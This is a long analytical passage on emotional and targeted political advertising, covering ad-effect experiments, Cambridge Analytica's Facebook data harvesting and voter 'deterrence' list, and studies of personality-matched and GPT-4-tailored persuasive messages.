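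Another way to reduce the problem is to study anxiety about something other than a candidate. Schoen (2010), in *Die Wirtschaftskrise, Angst und politische Urteilsbildung*, examined German voters' anxiety about the economic crisis before the 2009 federal election. Among voters whom the crisis had made very anxious, party loyalty influenced the vote less and attitudes to issues influenced it more, as affective intelligence predicts. Dislike of a candidate is less likely to cause this kind of anxiety, but the evidence is still correlational. The University of Florida's *High Anxiety*, which used surveys from 2020 and 2021, also found a correlation: anxious voters were more likely to seek information about candidates and issues.

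### Party and emotion in the 2018 midterms

In Brader's experiments, the candidates belonged to the same party. When candidates belong to different parties, the same ad can arouse different emotions in different viewers. For *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* (2022), Grüning and Schubert showed eight real ads to 146 Americans in late October 2018, about a week before the midterm elections. Of these, 105 identified more with the Democrats and 41 more with the Republicans.

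Four of the ads were meant to move people and four to anger them, with two of each kind from each party. The moving ads emphasised community and people helping one another, as in a Senate campaign ad called "Bridges". The ads meant to anger people accused a particular opponent of wrongdoing. After every ad, participants rated their feelings and said how willing they were to vote for the sponsor, give money or persuade others.

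Viewers found moving ads more touching when the ads came from their own party. After attack ads, viewers who shared the sponsor's party were angrier at the politician under attack, while those from the other party were angrier at the sponsor. A campaign that measured only how much anger an ad produced could therefore mistake a backlash for success.

Participants' feelings also varied with the party they thought was behind the angry ads, even when they were wrong, which happened in more than a quarter of cases. This resembles the hint in Mohapatra and Mohapatra's small survey that voters judge an emotional message partly by who they think is speaking.

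People who felt more moved, or angrier at the politician under attack, were also more willing to support the ad's sponsor. Being moved was generally more strongly linked to support when the ad came from the viewer's own party. Grüning and Schubert conclude that emotional ads mainly mobilise existing supporters and win over few people from the other side. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not measure support for the candidates before the ads or include a group that saw no political ad. Party loyalty alone might lead a Democrat to report both being moved by a Democratic ad and being willing to vote for its sponsor, which is the problem Ladd and Lenz identified.

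The Republican results were also weaker. Moving ads from the two parties did not produce reliably different feelings in Republicans, and their anger at Democratic politicians did not make them more willing to support the Republican sponsors. With only 41 Republicans and eight hand-picked ads, the study cannot show whether the difference is due to the voters, the ads or chance.

### How much a campaign ad usually achieves

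Much larger experiments suggest that most ads have far smaller effects than Brader found. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. They tested 49 ads on 34,000 people over 29 weeks, using representative samples from the polling company YouGov. The control group saw a car insurance ad.

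On average, an ad improved opinion of the candidate it promoted, or damaged opinion of the one it attacked, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points in the direction its sponsor wanted, an effect too small for the study to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones. Residents of battleground states responded much like people elsewhere. When Coppock and colleagues averaged across all the ads, Democrats, Republicans and independents also responded similarly to one another.

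They estimated that effects on vote intention typically varied by about 2 points around the average. They call this small, but it would put most ads between a loss of 3.3 points and a gain of 4.7, enough to decide a close election. The estimate is uncertain, and their test could not rule out that all of the variation was due to chance. In the larger archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the spread was only about 0.3 points for ads in the 2020 presidential race, so the true variation in such races is probably much less than 2 points.

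The one partial exception was among Democrats. Ads favouring their own side moved their vote intention by 2.7 points in the intended direction, while the estimate for ads favouring Republicans was 2.3 points in the wrong direction. Republicans showed no such pattern. This may help a campaign decide whom to contact, but it is little help in tailoring ads, because a campaign can change an ad's emotion but not its own party.

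Brader's 26 points and the 0.7 points here are not directly comparable. He measured how much fear added to an ad's effect, in a race between less familiar candidates, and counted only movement towards the sponsor. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more ad in a presidential race already full of them. But Brader's small sample probably explains part of the gap. With 118 people, the difference in switching had to be about 16 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 3 points, an experiment that small would usually miss it, and any significant result would greatly exaggerate it.

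Coppock and colleagues use their own results to show how selective publication can mislead researchers. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidates' popularity, readers would have seen a few large effects, some in the wrong direction. Theorists might then have tried to explain why those particular ads worked or backfired.

Neither large collection directly tests Brader's main claims. Coppock and colleagues sorted ads into attacks and promotions, but an attack can arouse anger, fear or neither. Hewitt and colleagues recorded appeals to anger and enthusiasm but not fear, and they left out ads meant only to raise turnout, where enthusiasm should help most. They also compared existing ads, which differed in many ways besides emotion. So fear may still persuade voters and enthusiasm may still mobilise them, though the effects are probably much smaller than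 those Brader found in Massachusetts.

Evidence from real campaigns also points to modest effects. A study of Facebook and Instagram ads in the 2020 presidential election, which the Cato Institute summarises, put the upper limit of their effect at 30 net votes per additional $1,000 spent. Earlier research on television ads had estimated about 6 votes for the same amount. Neither figure separates emotional ads from other ads.

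Averages like these may hide larger effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect some subgroups. This is a reason to keep testing targeted ads, although the experiment concerned mobilisation rather than emotion. Panagopoulos and Wang (2025) note that few studies have examined the effects of reason and emotion on vote choice together, so researchers know little about their relative importance.

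Coppock and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test every way voters might differ. They did not measure personality, because they had spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones. Cambridge Analytica said it could use personality to choose the right message for each voter.

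## Cambridge Analytica's psychological targeting

Cambridge Analytica started in December 2013 as an American offshoot of SCL Group, a set of British companies that sold election consultancy. It offered campaigns psychographic profiling, the estimation of people's personality traits or values from data such as page likes or writing. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told newspapers how the company had obtained its Facebook data, and the story became a worldwide scandal. Investigators have since worked out in detail where the data came from, but they know much less about how campaigns used it. Nobody has measured whether the personality profiles won any votes.

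### How a quiz reached up to 87 million profiles

Much of the detail comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Phillips describes a partnership between Cambridge Analytica and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge. The company never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commission accepted its staff's uncontested account.

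At that time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users and their users' friends, even if the friends had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan already had such an app, which made him an attractive partner. In June 2014 his new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL to collect Facebook data, turn it into personality scores and match the scores to US voter records.

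A survey firm recruited Americans, for a few dollars each, to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts. About half at first refused to share their Facebook data. The partners then added a promise: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app took each user's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. It also took the names, birth dates, cities and page likes of users' friends.

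Reports of the scandal give different totals because they count different groups. Phillips writes that 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. After a three-year investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told Parliament in its final letter that the app had about 300,000 users worldwide (ICO, 2020). It also cited Facebook's estimate that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or roughly 290 for every user. Kogan eventually passed on data relating to about 30 million US voters, so Cambridge Analytica did not receive profiles of all 87 million.

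### From page likes to personality scores

Kogan scored people on five traits that psychologists often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is a lasting tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, so it is the most relevant trait for a campaign planning to use fear.

For people who took the quiz, Kogan had both their answers and their likes. He used these to train an algorithm to predict the answers from the likes alone. He could then score the friends, who had answered nothing. In its simplest form, such a model gives each page a weight and adds up the weights of the pages a person has liked:

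predicted trait = starting value + sum of the weights of the liked pages

The links between likes and personality need not make obvious sense. Phillips gives the example of someone whose likes include hip-hop, George W. Bush and the romantic comedy *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*. Together, these could point to a conventional, conservative personality. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.

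The scores were of little use to a campaign until Kogan and SCL matched the profiles to voter files by name, date of birth and location. According to the ICO, a finished record could include a voter's address, how often they voted, the party they probably supported and their predicted personality.

### What the company said it could do

In a talk in New York in September 2016, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, used gun rights to explain the company's psychological targeting. Voters who scored high on neuroticism and conscientiousness would see a frightening ad that showed a burglar breaking into a house and presented a gun as protection. Voters who cared more about tradition and family would see a warmer ad for the same policy, showing a father and son out hunting.

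In its marketing material, SCL said it had more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. The most detailed data set it found evidence of had 3,000 items on each of 100 million people, mostly ordinary consumer data. The personality data covered 30 million people, 13 per cent of the number advertised, with ten items on each.

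The company's technology was also less special than its marketing suggested. The ICO found that its analysts mostly used free, widely available software, tried several standard models and kept whichever predicted best. This is normal practice and can work well, but any competent rival could have done it. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

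### What it did for Cruz and Trump

Senator Ted Cruz's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination paid Cambridge Analytica about $5.8 million. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the company's personality models had proved unreliable in that campaign, according to a former Cruz aide and another consultant. In an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the company had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. This suggests the company had trouble predicting even which candidate people liked, which should be easier than predicting which emotion would move them.

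After Cruz lost, the company went to work for Donald Trump. Its staff joined the campaign's digital operation in San Antonio, alongside a team from the Republican National Committee. The *New York Times* reported that company executives had conceded they never used personality profiling for Trump.

Later evidence makes that concession harder to accept in full. SBS's *Trump campaign worked to deter black voters to win last election* describes leaked 2016 campaign data that sorted voters into psychological types supplied by Cambridge Analytica, such as "Closed", "Thinker" and "Adventurer". The ICO also found signs that the company had applied models based on predicted personality to Republican National Committee data. But the presence of these labels in a database does not show that anyone used them to choose ads. The ICO suspected that the Trump campaign had used some of Kogan's data, but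 could not determine which data went into which part of any campaign.

### Voters marked for "deterrence"

The most serious allegation against the Trump campaign is that it tried to discourage people from voting. In September 2020 Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, reported that it had obtained the campaign's 2016 database, which covered almost 200 million Americans. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues found in *Revealed* that an algorithm had sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight groups, including one called "Deterrence" that contained 3.5 million Black Americans. Trump's chief data scientist later publicly described this group as people the campaign hoped would not vote.

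| State | Black share of population | Black share of "Deterrence" group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 32% | 61% | 1.9 |
| North Carolina | 22% | 46% | 2.1 |
| Wisconsin | 5.4% | 17% | 3.1 |

These ratios could arise without anyone selecting voters by race. In exit polls cited by CNN (2020), 89 per cent of Black voters supported Hillary Clinton, so an algorithm built to identify likely Clinton voters would pick out Black voters disproportionately even without data on race. The effect on who gets discouraging ads would be the same. The algorithm would not need personality scores either, so the deterrence list is weak evidence that the campaign used psychographic profiling.

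Whether the campaign acted on the list is disputed. Trump's 2020 campaign called the report "fake news", and an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign had not used the material, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020). Brad Parscale, the 2016 digital director, had earlier said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that no campaign had targeted African Americans. But Rabkin and colleagues cite a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica reported aiming a video at Black voters and spending $55,000 on it in Georgia. The video showed Clinton using the phrase "super predators", which she had applied to Black youths. CNN had not seen the data and could not verify the findings, but it cited an October 2016 Bloomberg report in which a campaign official described trying to depress Clinton's vote.

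Cambridge Analytica's plans for psychological targeting are better documented than how it carried them out. Many of the Facebook ads were "dark posts", which could disappear once the campaign stopped paying for them, and Facebook had no public ad library then. Unless Facebook or the campaign releases the records, outsiders can't reconstruct who saw which ads.

The effect on turnout is even less certain. In 2016, Black turnout in a presidential election fell for the first time in 20 years, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and CNN notes that Clinton had failed to energise many Black, Latino and younger voters. The video also ran 402 times on television in October, so people outside the "Deterrence" group could have seen it too, and comparing them with people in the group would not isolate its effect. Krishnan Guru-Murthy, who presented the Channel 4 report, called the impact "impossible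 to measure".

The Cato Institute cited an upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000 for 2020. As a rough estimate, the $55,000 spent on ads in Georgia in 2016 would have gained at most 1,650 votes at that rate, in a state Trump won by about 211,000. The 2016 ads may have worked differently, but they would have had to be more than a hundred times as effective to decide Georgia.

### The dispute over Brexit

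The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the 2016 referendum in which the UK voted to leave the European Union, beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave. Many people believe the company helped the Leave side win. The ICO thought Kogan's data could not have helped, because what he had shared with the company concerned US voters.

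In an annex to the same letter, however, the ICO adds that the company did appear to do limited work for Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group, by analysing UKIP membership data. Leave.EU had once said it had hired the company, and its co-founder Arron Banks later conceded that "a better choice of words" might have been possible.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that newspapers had treated a letter of limited scope as a general acquittal of the Leave campaigns. The objection is reasonable, since the ICO was investigating the use of personal data, not all possible wrongdoing. Part of the remaining suspicion concerns AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that built software for SCL and placed ads for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. The ICO found that the two companies had a very close relationship and that SCL had directly paid Facebook bills for AggregateIQ. AggregateIQ says it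 was only a contractor. For Vote Leave, it used the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools for finding similar people. The ICO found no evidence that personality scores were used to target British voters through AggregateIQ.

### How accurate the predictions could be

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a personality prediction by its correlation with the person's own questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel found correlations of about 0.43 for openness and 0.30 for neuroticism when they predicted traits from Facebook likes. A campaign that used predictions with a correlation of 0.30 to divide voters into a more anxious half and a less anxious half would put about 60 per cent of them in the right half, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

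The company's interest began with the claim that likes could reveal someone's personality better than friends, family or even a spouse could. A 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that predictions from likes beat friends' judgements on average, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.49, but neither was very accurate. At a correlation of 0.56, the software would put about three people in ten in the wrong half of the population for a given trait.

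Cambridge Analytica's own predictions may have been worse. The ICO found that its models had some success with people whose data was used to train them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, which includes nearly all the voters in a campaign's database.

A correct personality score would still not tell a campaign which ad to send. An anxious person may respond badly to a frightening ad, and a calm person may respond well to it. Take the earlier invented electorate, split evenly between fear and hope, where the fitting ad gains 3 points and the other ad 1. Suppose that personality indicates the right emotion for 70 per cent of voters, and that likes identify the right personality for 60 per cent. A voter gets the fitting ad if both guesses are right or if both are wrong:

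0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

| What the campaign knows | Voters who get the fitting ad | Matching effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter's best emotion | 100% | 1.0 |
| Each voter's true personality | 70% | 0.4 |
| Personality predicted from likes | 54% | 0.08 |

Together, two guesses that are each better than chance produce a gain of 0.08 percentage points, or eight votes for every 10,000 people reached. Matching profiles to the wrong voters would reduce the gain further. The 70 per cent figure is probably a generous assumption. Controlled tests of personality-matched ads offer better evidence on that step, though they test the general idea rather than what Cambridge Analytica did in 2016.

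### Why Trump's victory proves little

Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, and his victory, after most forecasters had expected him to lose, did more for the company's reputation than any experiment. Ted Cruz had used the company earlier, but he lost the Republican nomination to Trump before Trump's campaign hired it. Any judgment of the company's influence based on election results should include both campaigns.

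A consultancy whose methods had no effect would still work for the winner in about half of evenly matched two-candidate races. Over five such races, it would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one victory to advertise (1 − 0.5⁵).

Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost anything that helped him could have been decisive, including where the candidates campaigned. This makes it more tempting to wrongly credit psychological targeting with his win. The Trump campaign also spent £44 million on Facebook ads and ran almost six million versions of them, according to Rabkin and colleagues. That much advertising may well have mattered in such close states, but this would be evidence for buying and testing a lot of ads, which a campaign can do without knowing anyone's personality.

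### What happened to the company and to Facebook

Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. No court ruled on whether voters were manipulated, but Nix is among the few individuals to have faced consequences. The UK banned him from running companies for seven years. A British court also fined SCL Elections, the affiliate that had signed the contract with Kogan, for ignoring an order to deal properly with a request from David Carroll, an American professor, for the data it held on him. The ICO gives the fine as £18,000, while the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019) gives it as £15,000 plus £6,000 in costs.

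That committee of British MPs put much of the blame on Facebook. In 2011 Facebook had agreed with the FTC to get users' consent before sharing their data. The committee concluded that the scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied. Facebook's representative, Richard Allan, told the MPs that its privacy controls had amounted to consent. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of the app users' friends did not know the app existed.

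Facebook, now called Meta, has faced claims over the affair ever since. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, lists most of the US settlements:

| Who brought the claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | £500,000 |
| Federal Trade Commission | $5 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, for misleading investors | $100 million |
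| Facebook users | $725 million |
| Shareholders, against the company's directors | $190 million |
| 46 US states and two territories | $459 million |
| New Mexico | $25 billion, which Meta plans to appeal |

New Mexico sued Facebook on its own, and in September 2026 a jury there found the company liable for deceiving users about privacy. The two-week trial centred on the quiz data, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*. The jury counted more than 43 million violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219 billion, but the judge cut it to $25 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*. Meta's lawyers argued that the jury had never found that anyone in New Mexico saw the misleading statements or suffered harm. Legal experts think Meta has strong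 grounds for getting the penalty reduced, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*.

The cases behind these sums concerned privacy, security and misleading statements. The claimants did not have to show that an ad had changed anyone's vote, so the sums do not measure how powerful the targeting was, although they are sometimes taken to.

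### A serious attempt and an oversold product

One reading is that Cambridge Analytica seriously tried to manipulate voters. It helped to obtain millions of people's data through a false promise, estimated their personalities without asking them and offered to choose their ads based on their anxieties. Wylie also told Congress that it sold services to discourage people from voting. Another reading is that the company marketed ordinary data analysis as a psychological weapon because that was easier to sell. The regulator's findings about standard software, inflated numbers and sceptical staff support this second reading.

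Both readings can be true, because the first concerns what the company was willing to do and the second concerns what it was able to do. A company can break its promises in order to get data that turns out to be nearly useless. The two readings may even have reinforced each other. Critics who said the company could control elections were repeating its sales pitch, and clients who believed the pitch had a reason to pay for more data.

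The distinction between taking people's data and persuading them matters for deciding what to do about such companies. The people whose data Kogan collected had grounds for complaint even if no campaign used it, and better privacy rules would address that complaint. The fear that psychological targeting can swing elections needs evidence that ads matched to voters' psychological profiles work better than good unmatched ads, and the Cambridge Analytica affair produced none.

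## Experiments that match political ads to the recipient

In several experiments on the kind of matching that Cambridge Analytica sold, people rated an ad slightly higher when it suited their personality. Matched ads have done less well against a single good ad shown to everyone. All of these experiments used messages that people could read or watch but not reply to.

### Ads matched to personality

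In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that ads for consumer products drew more clicks and purchases when they suited the viewer's personality. Krotzek (2019) tried a similar approach with a political candidate in *Inside the Voter's Mind*. In an online experiment, 199 American adults took a personality test and then had 30 seconds to look at one of five ads, assigned at random, for an invented candidate for Congress. Each ad appealed to one of the five traits that Aleksandr Kogan had scored for Cambridge Analytica. For example, the ad for neuroticism stressed threats and uncertainty, and the ad for agreeableness stressed cooperation. Krotzek measured how well an ad fit a person by that person's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait the ad addressed.

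Each extra point of fit made people warmer towards the candidate by 3.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 15 points between the worst and best possible fit. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure per point could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 7.2. Fit had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to vote for the candidate, and it didn't reliably change how pleasant they found their emotional response to the ad.

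The extra warmth may have come from participants' personalities rather than from the matching. An agreeable person who saw the agreeableness ad counted as well matched, but agreeable people may be warmer towards any candidate. Krotzek adjusted for gender, political interest and party, but not for this tendency. The ads may also have been too alike, since participants who saw the ad for a particular trait did not rate the candidate reliably higher on that trait than other participants did.

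Zarouali, Dobber and colleagues (2022), in *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting*, estimated extraversion from people's writing, since a campaign can't give every voter a questionnaire. Participants wrote a message on a website that resembled Facebook, according to DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020). An algorithm classified them as extraverts or introverts by looking for words typical of each group. The researchers then showed each person a political ad that matched or clashed with the result. The second of their two experiments used emotionally charged ads. Earlier research had suggested that introverts are more sensitive to messages with a gloomy undertone.

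Zarouali and colleagues concluded that ads matching people's personality persuade them more strongly. However, Decker and Krämer point out in *Is Personality Key?* (2023) that the ads came only from parties that already fitted the participant's broad political orientation. Tom Dobber, one of the Dutch researchers, similarly told a broadcaster that targeting could not turn a member of the centre-right VVD into a voter for the green party GroenLinks, though it might give someone the final push towards a particular party.

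Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, chose a different trait, openness to experience. They started with ten real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. A language model estimated how strongly each ad's text would attract people high in openness. Participants rated how persuasive they found each ad on a scale from 1 to 5 and completed an openness questionnaire. The researchers then calculated how far apart the person and the ad were:

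mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness|

Both quantities are in standard deviations, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. In two further experiments, Simchon and colleagues tested whether AI could produce the matched ads. They gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a definition of openness and asked for two versions of each ad, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. They then used the language model that had scored the original ads to check whether the new versions differed in the intended direction.

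| Ads | People | Fall in rating for each standard deviation of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads | 440 | 0.07 points |
| Real Facebook ads, repeated | 804 | 0.08 points |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | 803 | 0.01 points (not significant) |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 804 | 0.03 points |

GPT-3's result may be weak because its two versions of each ad were too similar. In the check, they differed by only 0.07 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT's. The researchers used the ten pairs from each model that differed most, but the ChatGPT ads still showed less than half the effect of the real ones.

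Simchon and colleagues accept that these effects are small but argue they could matter in a large electorate. In a simulation, they estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they counted someone as persuaded if their rating of the ad rose past 3, the middle of the scale. Many of these people would have moved from just below the middle to just above it, and none had said they would vote differently.

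Of these experiments, only the second by Zarouali and colleagues used emotionally charged ads throughout. One of Krotzek's five ads stressed threats, but the others appealed to motives such as order or creativity. Simchon and colleagues asked the AI to appeal to a taste for new or familiar experiences, not to fear or hope. Zarouali and colleagues matched their emotional Dutch ads to extraversion, so they did not test what happens when a campaign learns which emotion moves a particular voter and uses it.

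### Ads matched to what people already believe

Prior attitudes mattered more than personality in a German experiment. Decker and Krämer asked 368 people for their views on environmental policies, then showed them three Facebook-style ads about coal-fired power stations, bicycle-friendly streets and planting forests. The ads came from an invented party called Demokratie Neu Denken ("Rethink Democracy"). Some participants saw ads that agreed with their views, while others saw ads that opposed their views.

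Decker and Krämer also randomly varied the ads' style. Some ads used the confident, forceful language thought to suit extraverts, while others used questions and suggestions thought to suit introverts. The table shows how much higher people scored the ad and the party when the ad took their side. All scales run from 1 to 5, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Forceful style | Gentle style |
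|---|---|---|
| Rating of the ad | +0.9* | +0.7* |
| Rating of the party | +0.6* | +0.3 |
| Willingness to vote for the party | +0.6* | +0.3 |

The figures for willingness to vote need some caution, because the confidence intervals printed beside them do not fit the differences.

Matching the style to personality achieved much less. The more extraverted people were, the better they rated forceful ads compared with gentle ones, but this explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. Matching had no reliable effect on what people thought of the party or whether they would vote for it. Style made the most difference when people disagreed with the ad. They were half a point more willing to vote for the party if the ad was gentle, perhaps because forceful ads made them feel pressured. Decker and Krämer varied how assertive the ads were, but did not try to make some frightening and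 others hopeful.

People can agree with an ad without being persuaded by it. The students in Taber and Lodge's research, for example, gave higher ratings to arguments for their own side. To find out whether an ad for cycle lanes changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to ask about cycle lanes again afterwards, or compare viewers' answers with those of people who had not seen it. Decker and Krämer asked about the policies only beforehand, and all their participants saw ads.

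An ad that people already agree with can still win their votes without changing their opinions. The participants knew nothing about the invented party, so learning that it shared their view on coal would be a sensible reason to support it.

The invented party took whichever side the experiment required, which would be harder for a real party. It would be dishonest for a real party to tell some voters that it would close coal power stations and others that it would keep them open. Carrella and colleagues warn that opponents cannot challenge such contradictory promises if only the sender and the recipient see them.

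A party can tailor its messages more honestly by choosing which of its real positions to mention to each voter. Druckman describes a study by Kyle Endres in which messages told voters where they agreed with Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate. Democrats and independents who received them became more likely to support Romney or not to vote. The messages could work by drawing attention to a point of agreement, without changing anyone's views on energy or gun rights.

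Campaigns can also use a value that someone already holds to argue for a policy that person opposes, which better tests whether a matched message can change an opinion. Druckman reports that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws when messages presented pollution as a threat to purity. But another study found that neither religious nor economic arguments made conservatives more supportive of policies against climate change. Evidently, a campaign can know someone's values and still fail to write a message that persuades them.

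### Matched ads against one strong ad

Ben Tappin and colleagues ran the four-group experiment that MIT News describes. They first tested many video ads on more than 23,000 people in 2022. Each ad supported either a bill on US citizenship or a universal basic income, under which the government would pay everyone a regular sum. The researchers then used the responses to train a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best on each type of person.

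The researchers then recruited more than 5,000 new people for the four groups. The matched ads were about 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single ad and, according to Druckman, about three times as persuasive as an ad chosen at random.

Together, these figures give a rough idea of how much a campaign gains from testing ads and from matching them. If a random ad moves support by 1 point, a matched ad moves it by 3 points and the best single ad by about 1.8 (3 / 1.7). Finding the best ad adds about 0.8 points, and matching adds about another 1.2.

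This is the strongest evidence for a matching effect, but it supports a much simpler practice than the one Cambridge Analytica advertised. Matching on one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching on several. The benefit varied considerably between the two policies. Tappin and colleagues ran another experiment with ads on several issues instead of one, and found that matching had no advantage over the best single ad.

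Real campaigns would find it harder to train such a model. David Rand, one of the researchers, notes that a company selling products online can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting. A campaign gets much less reliable information about whether an ad changed someone's vote.

Language models can tailor messages without a large test beforehand. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts surveyed 8,587 Americans online for *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Participants first gave details such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of these details. Others read an untailored GPT-4 message or one tailored to details that were not theirs, and a control group read nothing.

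The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved people towards its position, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Untailored | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

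Tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than untailored ones on average, though this gap could be due to chance. The plausible range for the average effect of tailoring runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8. Tailored messages were reliably worse on China and NATO. Adding more personal details did not reliably help, and it made no clear difference which details GPT-4 used.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons. The best arguments on these issues may simply appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately, or reduced the groups to stereotypes. A message based on the assumption that religious voters care about tradition could put off those who don't. Participants were also 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written the message when it was tailored to them.

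GPT-4's instructions let it adapt its arguments, tone and style to the reader, so some tailored messages may have been more emotional than others. But the researchers did not assign particular emotions, so the experiment can't show whether a frightening message would have worked better on some people than on others.

### Why the comparison message matters

In the NATO results, messages tailored to the reader beat those tailored to the wrong details by 4.7 points but did 2.8 points worse than untailored messages. A researcher who left out the untailored messages would have reported a large gain from tailoring.

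A mismatched ad may be less persuasive than one written for everyone. For example, an argument written for a retired farmer may sound odd to a student in a city. The personality experiments by Krotzek, by Zarouali and colleagues and by Simchon and colleagues all compared better matches with worse ones, so they probably overstate what a campaign would gain by tailoring its ads.

Ads assigned at random are a fairer comparison, but beating them doesn't prove that matching ads to voters helped. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) designed an experiment around the 2020 presidential election in which a control group saw one of five ads against Joe Biden at random. A model then used the responses to choose an ad for each person. Even if all voters responded in the same way, such a model could beat random assignment by giving everyone the strongest ad, which a campaign could do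 without any data about individual voters.

The statistical method can also hide the benefit of choosing a better ad. When Simchon and colleagues estimated the effect of personality fit, they adjusted for some ads getting higher ratings from everyone. This is the right way to isolate the effect of fit, but it leaves out what a campaign could gain by using its best ad. Tom Stafford, a psychologist who replotted their data, found that ratings varied far more between ads than with personality fit. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, he concludes that campaigns should worry more about making ads persuasive to everyone.

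Stafford cites research by David Broockman and colleagues in which political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade people. The professionals also disagreed with one another. A campaign that wants one strong message for everyone therefore has to test several.

Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with an untailored text they called the "best message". GPT-4 had written this text when asked to persuade a general reader, and they had not tested it against alternatives. Tailoring did not beat it. Tappin and colleagues used a stronger comparison, a single ad that had beaten many others in a large test, and found that tailoring did beat that ad.

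The most likely reason is that the researchers matched ads to people in different ways. Tappin and colleagues had data on how thousands of people had responded to each ad, while GPT-4 predicted what would appeal to someone from a short list of personal details. The issues and formats also differed, so the comparison does not confirm this explanation. But it suggests that a campaign should test which ads work on which voters before relying on a theory about their personalities or emotions.

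### Newer experiments with AI-written messages

Two experiments published in 2025 found the same pattern as Hackenburg and Margetts. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* used GPT-4 to try to change people's minds about immigration (1,862 participants) and about teachers bringing their political views into the classroom (1,819). Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and opinions. Unless participants started out neutral, the message argued against their existing view, so the experiments tested whether the messages changed people's views, not just whether people agreed with them.

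Tailored and untailored messages both changed opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring had no clear advantage. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points but might have missed a smaller one. The messages had a similar-sized effect on people's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position.

The researchers also had an AI model summarise the main argument of every message. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments, which could explain why tailoring achieved so little. A language model told that the reader is a 60-year-old Catholic may change its examples and tone without finding an argument more convincing to that person.

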